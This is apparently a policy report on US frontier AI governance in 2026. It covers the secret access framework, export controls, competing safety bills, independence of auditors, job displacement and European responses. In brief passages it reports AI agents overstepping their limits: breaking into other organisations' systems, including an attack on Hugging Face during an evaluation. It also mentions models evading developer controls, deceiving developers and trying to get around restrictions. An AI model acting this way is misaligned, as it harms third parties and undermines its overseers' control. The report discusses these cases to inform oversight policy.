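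On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the August framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the progressive consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and operational details. They also noted that Congress was trying to write its own rules without full access to the ones already in use.

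In August, five Democratic senators complained about "opaque standards" and unpredictable oversight (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Secrecy makes abuse easier because a group denied a model might never learn why its rival got it first. The Center for American Progress describes three hypothetical cases. Officials could approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democratic one. A president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a rival, perhaps one in which his family had invested. Officials could also privately demand changes to a model's output about politics before allowing its release. No public evidence shows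 that any of these has happened.

Retaliation is better documented, at least in Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic, though the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed with her. The June export controls are a separate decision, and the Center acknowledges that they may have been legitimate or that another administration might have imposed them too. It objects that outsiders have no good way to check. It wants Congress to require disclosure whenever officials restrict a model, to give the affected parties access to the courts, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule the decision.

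### What existing law allows

Commerce's June letter relied partly on the power to impose interim controls under the Export Control Reform Act. That power covers emerging technologies that the government has already identified through an interagency process, and the act requires that process to include a public comment period. A challenger could argue that Commerce skipped a required step.

A foreigner who uses a hosted model may also not be receiving an export at all. Even the act's rule on deemed exports requires a release of technology or source code, and the user never receives the weights. Commerce could reply that the model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as working attack code, but that argument would justify blocking certain answers more easily than blocking every foreign user.

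A different part of the act fits a hosted service better, because it lets the government control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services even if no item crosses a border. But that power would not easily justify a ban on every foreign user.

Getting a judge to decide these questions is hard. The act exempts Commerce's export decisions from most of the ordinary court review that businesses use to challenge agency decisions as arbitrary. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win. If the government withdraws a restriction quickly, it may also never have to defend it in court. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and in the Pentagon case Judge Lin took 17 days to issue even a preliminary order.

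Free speech offers another route. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export licensing of encryption source code, and in 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that it violated the First Amendment. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before any final decision. Publishing a model's weights resembles publishing source code more closely than running a paid service does, so the constitutional argument is stronger for open-weight models, which the August framework does not restrict, than for the hosted models that the government has restricted.

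Officials can also violate the First Amendment without issuing an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress views they dislike. A developer would have difficulty using that ruling to challenge a request to delay a launch while hospitals fix their software, but could much more easily challenge officials who made release depend on how a model answers questions about the president.

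### The administration's reply

The administration can cite the order's disclaimer about licensing and the White House's denial that it approves releases. But that denial is hard to reconcile with the "green light" for GPT-5.6, unless a request still counts as voluntary when no company has publicly refused it.

Its reply on legality is better. Congress gave Commerce its export powers, so an official who uses them is applying a statute, even if Congress did not have chatbots in mind. Officials also have a fair point about speed. Commerce restricted two models within days of learning of a way around their safeguards, while most of the duties in the strongest bill before Congress would not apply for 18 months.

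But the need for speed justifies only emergency power, which the critics would grant. The Center for American Progress, for example, would give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. A statute could let an official act the same day, then require written reasons within a week and a court hearing soon after. Cairncross's complaint that regulation goes out of date applies more to detailed technical standards than to a duty to give reasons.

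### The case for binding safety duties

Safety advocates think the larger danger is that the government does too little. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for mandatory standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. They cited the summer's break-ins and several whistleblowers' accounts. They wrote that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary transparency would "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

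The most persuasive argument for binding law is about competition between developers. A company that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to one that does not, so even a careful company has reason to hurry. A binding rule can remove that disadvantage by applying to all developers, at least within the country that passes it.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. This goes beyond how the White House has used access rules, because a developer could automate its research without giving any customer a new model. The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI development is common inside the industry, but not that the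 signatories agree on a particular law.

Other campaigners have gone to court without waiting for Congress. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

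Those warnings are useful evidence, because a company can't easily dismiss a risk that its chief executive has described in public. But the nonprofits are asking one court to settle a question of national policy using a general law on business conduct. A judge has no staff to test models and no obvious way to decide which ones are too advanced. The halt the nonprofits want also goes much further than any of the main bills in Congress.

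### From mandatory testing to three bills

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers above a set amount of computing to have the Department of Energy test their models before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that by mid-September 2026 the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote. The push for mandatory review stopped in the Senate on 29 September, the day of the voluntary accord.

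The House was working on a different model, in which private auditors would do the testing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after releasing a much longer discussion draft, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. In September, OpenAI endorsed the plan for outside reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

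The most contested part was preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The July bill was narrower and would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*. Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would survive. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

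Two more bills appeared in the first days of December. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both bills with the revised FRONTIER Act. The table follows that comparison and adds details from earlier versions of FRONTIER where marked. A dash means the paper describes no specific provision.

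| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who may block a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, whose approval a developer needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, who could also issue emergency orders to halt a model |
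| Internal use | July version: the government could suspend development as well as deployment | Approval is tied to release | Tests before internal as well as external deployment |
| Penalties and liability | June draft: $1 million for each violation | – | Civil penalties, and liability for unintended actions that models take against third parties |
| Limits on the pace of capability | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI could require limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them |
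| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start | July version: 180 days to write three main sets of rules | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

MONITOR comes closest to writing the present system into law, because it would keep approval before release and give it a legal basis. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. SAFE is the strongest on safety and the only one with sponsors from both parties, though one Republican sponsor does not make it likely to pass.

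Whichever bill passed would depend on people the government mostly does not have yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that requirements to pass a test before release bind only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Under MONITOR, a staff shortage could delay safe models or encourage officials to approve models without much scrutiny. SAFE would need evaluators skilled enough to question a developer's best researchers, and the companies can pay such people far more than the government can.

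SAFE's liability rule would help when an agent hurts somebody who never agreed to use it. Hugging Face, for instance, was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the July break-in. A developer that has to pay for such harm has a financial reason to contain its models even when no inspector is watching. Cases will be harder when customers have set up the agents themselves, because a court would have to decide how much of the fault lay in the model and how much in the permissions the customer granted.

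The limits on pace are the most ambitious idea in the three bills. Hashim and colleagues say these limits would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, since the agency could also require "meaningful human oversight". The growth of capabilities is hard to measure because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to enforce but could also restrict harmless research.

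For critics of executive power, SAFE is risky because it would give emergency authority to the Commerce Department, which restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. The sponsors promise due process and say the authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). How well that promise protects a company depends on how soon the company could get before a judge. A law that granted the power without prompt review would give favouritism a firmer legal basis than it has now.

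### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic, which has faced more government disapproval than any other developer, confidentially circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

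Commerce would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", objected that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

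The draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and kept state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The nonprofits sought something close to this a month later. The draft also did not let Commerce set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim therefore argued that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than under present law, though he approved of its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

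Anthropic defended the bill by saying it would put into law proposals the company had been making publicly since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

A company that lost two models overnight has good reason to want a judge involved, and a court hearing addresses the main concern of people who fear executive power. But the draft placed nearly all the burden on the government. A fairer version would let officials suspend a model immediately, require them to justify it within days, and require the court to consider the harm on both sides.

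In November, Dario Amodei asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would restrict developers' own use of the model, and customers might not notice. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture".

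The power to block training is the biggest difference from the October draft, because it could stop a dangerous model before it exists. It also requires more foresight, because officials would have to predict the hacking skills of a model still in training from its size, its data and the behaviour of earlier versions, instead of testing a finished model.

### Regulating companies, and California's first year

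Most of these proposals depend on judging whether a particular model is dangerous. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that the law instead single out companies, for example by how much they spend on AI research, and regulate how they manage risk. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank controls its lending without approving each loan.

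Placing legal duties on companies rather than on individual models has clear advantages for agents and unreleased models. The duties cover models that staff use internally, and they don't lapse when a developer renames a model or combines several into one product. However, a small company could build something dangerous while spending less than the threshold at which the duties apply. Even a well-run company can make a very bad decision about one model, so supervising companies doesn't remove the need for an emergency power over models.

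California already has a law partly like this. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, to issue a report with each new model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require a licence or an outside audit. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

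In its first year, California's SB 53 became a template for other laws. New York and Illinois passed their own laws on frontier AI, and Anthropic's draft used California's language to define catastrophic harm. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, that how California carries out the law will matter for AI governance well beyond the state. Developers meanwhile kept releasing frontier models, so publishing safety plans has not obviously slowed them.

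The year also exposed a gap in California's law. While it was in force, models from OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, broke into other organisations' systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm such as death or injury, with an exception for models that deceive their developers. A break-in that hurt nobody might therefore not count. The July FRONTIER Act treated loss of control as an incident in itself, which would cover near misses.

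In September, safety groups were still telling the Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public knew whether companies were keeping their own commitments. SB 53 lets the public see what a company has promised, but someone with access to the company's models and records has to check whether it kept those promises.

### Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Under the September accord, each company will choose and pay its own outside auditor, so an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Anthropic's draft bill forbade payment that depended on an evaluation's results, but a developer could comply with that rule and still hire a more lenient auditor next time. The draft also let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome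 audits available".

An experiment in another industry suggests that this worry is justified and that better rules can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement on a random group of factories. The researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the pollution to check the reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

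Rechecking an AI audit is less reliable than rechecking a measurement of chimney smoke, because two competent testers may disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon. It therefore matters more who picks the auditor. Developers could still pay for audits through a levy, as long as a regulator assigned the auditors and the developers could not dismiss them.

The July FRONTIER Act had some of these protections. The government would license the auditors, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report each year on whether they remained independent, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, backs the bill and favours a "competitive market" of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, but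 catastrophes are rare, so a careless auditor might collect fees for years before a bad outcome exposed it.

Government evaluators would not depend on developers for business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But government evaluators would still answer to the president, and a White House that wanted to punish a company could pressure them more easily than private evaluators. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff calls for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. One way to protect these monitors from commercial and political pressure would be to give them fixed terms and require them to report to Congress as well as to Commerce.

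Independence is of little use to an auditor who sees only what a customer sees. To judge whether a developer controls its models, an auditor would need at least:

- the strongest internal models, including versions without safeguards and earlier versions from training
- complete logs of what agents did inside the company, including failed attempts to get around restrictions
- private interviews with staff, and the company's own incident reports
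- enough computing and time to run its own tests
- the right to report a danger to the regulator without the developer's consent.

The logs matter most for agents. An auditor who tested OpenAI's finished models through a normal account would have been very unlikely to discover that they had attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

Companies have reasons to resist such access even when they have no problems to hide. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics of the June draft objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements. Every outsider who can copy a model's weights is another person a foreign spy could bribe or hack. Auditors could reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the weights and logs there, as long as the developer could not edit the records before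 the auditors arrived.

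## The case for workers, and its absence from access rules

Auditors under these bills would check whether a model is dangerous. A model could pass all their tests and still replace many bookkeepers or call-center workers. Unions and their allies in Congress also regard this job loss as a harm to third parties. They want the people affected to have notice, bargaining rights or a share of the gains before employers use such a model.

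### An agent as a labour-market event

The argument begins with how quickly jobs could be lost. A factory that automates has to buy machines, install them and rearrange the building, so the job losses usually spread over years. But a hosted agent is available to all of its developer's customers on the day of release. If it can do most of an occupation's tasks, many employers could cut the same kind of job at about the same time, and the people they dismiss would be looking for work in a shrinking field.

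Workers also have more power before an employer adopts an agent than afterwards, because a strike worries management less once software can do part of the work. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, argues in its November brief *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* that workers are best placed to see how AI affects their jobs and what protection they need.

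Workers could also argue for consistency. The government already accepts that a new model can hurt people who never chose to use it, and it wants hospitals and banks to have time to prepare. A bookkeeper could ask for the same. But a hospital can use a delay to fix the weakness in its software, while a month's warning doesn't make a bookkeeper any harder to replace. The comparison is therefore a better argument for warning workers than for holding back a model.

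The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, set out its demands in a June resolution. *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026) calls for workers to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. It demands that public and private employers bargain over the technology, and that government, employers and technology companies share responsibility for a stronger safety net. Most of these demands would bind employers that use AI models. But the resolution also asks for a "worker voice" in AI research and development, which could give unions influence over a model before any employer has it.

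Some unions have already won contract clauses that limit what employers may do with AI, and these clauses are access rules too. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has put AI protections into every agreement it has negotiated, its chief negotiator said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. The protections include consent and pay for digital replicas of performers, and notice and bargaining over synthetic performers. The Communications Workers of America has drawn up principles for bargaining over AI with members from call centres, journalism and technology companies, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Shapes the Future of AI at Work with New Principles*.

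Most workers have no such contract. About one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the share is lower in the private sector. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* and the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* therefore favour sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets terms for a whole industry. Such an agreement would also help employers that want to introduce agents slowly but fear losing business to faster rivals.

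### What lawmakers have proposed

Allied lawmakers have mostly proposed reporting, taxes, training and income support. Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) describes the main reporting bill. Details of the tax, training and income support proposals come from Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Bramwell's *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) and Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026).

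| Bill and lead sponsors | What it would do | When it would help a worker |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Warner and Hawley, 2025; House version, June 2026) | Make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department | Indirectly, by informing later policy |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, August 2026) | Tax large AI companies to pay for jobs in fields such as housing and child care, at a rate that rises with unemployment | After a layoff |
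| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly, September 2026) | Tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits | Before a layoff, through training, or after it |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Wyden, October 2026) | Set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, cover more workers and pay for up to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% | After a layoff |

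None of the four would delay a model or restrict who can buy it. Casar's tax comes closest, because it could raise the price of using one. It would tax a company on the value of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) it sells or on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The developer of an open-weight model may sell neither tokens nor AI products, so the bill would tax a company that deploys such a model to reduce workforce costs. Someone would have to establish why that company had cut its staff. The tax on tokens would also apply equally whether an agent replaces a nurse or only does the nurse's paperwork.

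The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) both endorsed Senator Mark Kelly's bill in statements collected in his *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

States have done more about layoff notices. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation has caused a mass layoff. According to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a briefing from the law firm Littler, the notice period stays at 60 days and the penalties do not change, so workers will learn more about why they are losing their jobs but will not hear any earlier. Giella gives the starting date as July 2027, while KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives 1 January. A similar rule took effect in Connecticut in October.

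### No role for labour in the access rules

Executive Order 14409 names no labour agency. Its text in the Federal Register lets the agencies that design the reviews coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include the Labor Department. But employment is not a ground for review, so an agent that could do the work of every accountant in the country would not be reviewed if it was poor at hacking. The order's only workforce clause directs the Office of Personnel Management to expand the ways the government hires cybersecurity specialists.

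The September accord does not address the effects on workers either. Its controls and audits are meant to catch models that misbehave, and an agent that takes over an accountant's work is working as its customer intended.

The three federal bills on frontier models also focus on danger. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reported that a draft circulating in June mainly covered developers and left out most companies that deploy AI, which hire and dismiss the workers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for a model's unintended actions, but this would usually not cover replacing workers, because companies do that intentionally. The Act's limits on capability growth might slow automation, though only as a side effect of a safety rule.

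All three bills would give unions one thing they wanted by leaving stronger state laws in force. In the spring, the AFL-CIO, the Service Employees International Union and dozens of other groups had asked Congress for "a floor, not a ceiling", in a letter that the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reproduces. Because states have passed most of the new protections so far, unions would lose a lot if federal law overrode state laws.

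### What the job figures measure

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers normally lay off or discharge well over a million. Giella reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 142,393 job cuts for which employers cited AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 cuts made up 21% of all the cuts the firm recorded.

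Both counts depend on what employers choose to say. An executive may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary, because it sounds more modern. Similarly, the public employees' union AFSCME says in its convention resolution *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026) that many officials facing budget shortfalls use AI as an excuse to eliminate jobs. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. In the year after New York added a question about AI to its official layoff notices, no employer filed a notice that cited AI. New York legislators have since passed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, and in August its supporters were urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

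Layoff counts also leave out people who were never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated in November that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the gap to hires that employers didn't make and named AI as a possible cause. If they are right, laws on layoff notices will miss most of the problem, because those laws don't cover jobs that employers decide not to advertise.

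The 1.5 million figure depends on the trend line behind it, and a forecast that starts from unusually strong years will make later ones look worse. Employers also hired heavily after the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, and either could explain part of the slowdown. The fall began only five months after ChatGPT appeared and well before capable agents did, so AI is unlikely to explain its beginning. RAISE US also has a position on policy, since its chief executive, Gina Raimondo, endorsed Kelly's bill.

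Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). The payroll change is much smaller than the margin of error in the government's survey of employers. The unemployment rate is more informative because it is hard to reconcile with mass displacement of workers so far, though it could still hide trouble in particular occupations or among people who have settled for worse jobs.

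Many employers appear to have barely started using AI. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau survey results cited by Fortune, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it daily. These percentages do not distinguish an office where one person drafts emails with a free chatbot from a company that has handed a department's work to agents.

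None of these figures isolates the effect of access to frontier models. To isolate it, researchers would need to know which employers got a particular model and when, then compare their hiring with that of similar employers who had to wait. The GPT-5.6 preview and the Fable 5 shutdown created gaps in access, but hiring rarely changes measurably within a few weeks. OpenAI's preview partners were also not a random sample, and customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to another developer's model.

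Better records would help. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that a bipartisan pair of senators wants more data on AI's effects, and it cites experts who suggest that changed tasks may matter more than mass unemployment. For access rules, the most useful additions would be the model's name and the date an employer began using it, which layoff counts don't include.

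### Protecting people instead of restricting models

Opponents of limits argue that the government should help people who lose their jobs and leave the technology alone. Rob Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a tech industry group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the AFL-CIO's efforts would lead to "slower wage and economic growth". He wanted unions to press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers instead.

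There is a good case for leaving jobs out of access rules. Delaying access to a model by 30 days postpones a job loss by about 30 days. An employer who cannot get the newest model may be able to automate the same work with last year's, or with an open-weight model from China. To protect one occupation, officials would also have to withhold a general-purpose model from everyone, including workers who could use it to earn more or to compete with a larger firm. Building trades workers would lose out if limits on AI reduced demand for data centres. Goldman estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, more than its count of AI layoffs, although few of the people laid off from jobs such as design will become electricians.

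Another advantage of income support is that nobody has to prove AI caused a job loss. Under Wyden's bill, a dismissed clerk would receive the same benefits whether the employer had bought an AI agent or lost a contract.

The unions' best reply is that governments often promise compensation and then fail to pay it. The AFL-CIO says nearly 200,000 workers were denied help because Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, lapsed. Workers who accepted freer trade in return for that programme had no way to enforce the bargain. That is a strong reason to fund support before agents spread and to give workers bargaining rights they can enforce themselves, but not much of a reason to delay a model's general release. A more modest reform would have the Labor Department estimate, during the existing review period, which occupations a model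 could affect. This would not lengthen the review, though testers would need to try the model on ordinary work as well as on hacking.

### Why security agencies have more leverage

When someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, an official can watch a demonstration and act within days, as the Commerce Department did in June. Job losses can't be demonstrated this way, because they are spread over thousands of employers and some are openings that were never posted. Monthly employment figures come too late to inform a decision about a model's release, and a convincing study of causes could take years.

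The agencies also have powers that labour officials lack. Commerce could restrict Anthropic's models because a statute lets it control exports, but no law lets the Labor Secretary hold back a product because it might replace people. The NSA can offer developers classified tests and knowledge of foreign hackers, while a union can offer knowledge of how people do their jobs, much of which developers can get from customers. The workers with the most obvious leverage over developers are the developers' own employees, more than 1,100 of whom signed July's letter on pacing AI.

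Unions also disagree about what they want. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces much of the division to data centres, which accounted for all the growth in nonresidential construction spending in July. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March. In August an official of an electricians' local defended data centres in the New York Times, and the president of the office workers' union replied that labour should unite against data centres because of the technology they make possible. State labour leaders who want faster action on AI also oppose a moratorium on data centres, according to *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (Axios, 2026).

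The AFT works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, but its president, Randi Weingarten, called in September for safety to come first, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) found that some leaders who embrace AI face resistance from their own members. Many workers also hold shares through their savings, so a collapse in AI companies' value would hurt them too.

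Limits on AI have public support, but unions have not turned it into a place in the government's reviews. In an AFL-CIO poll reported in *New Data Shows High Trust In Unions On AI, AFL-CIO Says* (Ryan, 2026), workers favoured limits on workplace AI by wide margins and trusted unions more than either political party to press for them. The federation had an interest in that result, but Mills Rodrigo also cites a Gallup finding that seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their area. Even the Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to rewrite the access system, treats job displacement as a separate problem that frontier AI rules alone will not solve.

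## What Europe, Britain and China want from access

Foreign governments, like unions, have no formal role in the American reviews, although their hospitals, banks and power companies run much of the same software as American ones. A flaw that a model finds in that software puts those organizations at risk whether or not they are allowed to use the model. The European Union is trying to influence access through law, while Britain has relied on developers' cooperation. China's developers publish strong models of their own.

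### How the June ban reached allies

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June restricted access to the two models by nationality. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Chatham House points out that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. A German engineer at an American bank would have lost the models while an American colleague kept them, but Anthropic could not tell such users apart, so both lost access. Legion, the legal technology company that sued over the directive, said its business suffered significantly when its Canadian teams lost the models.

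During the shutdown, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If the company can identify foreign users in another ban, Americans could keep their access while allies lose theirs. Allies might then be worse off than in June, when the ban also hurt American customers and gave them reason to press for its end.

One conclusion allied governments drew was that they should negotiate for higher priority for access. At the G7 summit in June, participants tried to agree on a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Such a scheme would help its members, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without.

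They also concluded that they needed models of their own. In Britain, a coalition that includes the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, according to RUSI. The EU had published a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the ban, so the ban strengthened an existing policy. In July, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of depending on "frontier AI systems made elsewhere that others can suddenly switch off".

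The Commission estimates that building frontier models in Europe would take hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private money. For comparison, it cites about €200 million of EU funding for AI-powered cybersecurity research in the current budget period. Europe will therefore probably depend on foreign frontier models for years, so the terms of access matter even to governments that want to end that dependence.

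### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission says that for the most advanced models, the office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. It can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

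These powers cover more dangers than the American review, which tests only cyber abilities. Developers must also address risks from biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, publicly sets out how developers must provide access to a model and how the Commission appoints outside experts. It also covers a company's right to see the file and respond to preliminary findings. Anthropic had nothing comparable before it lost two models in June.

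The Commission prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fail. It may also lack the staff to do much more. Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

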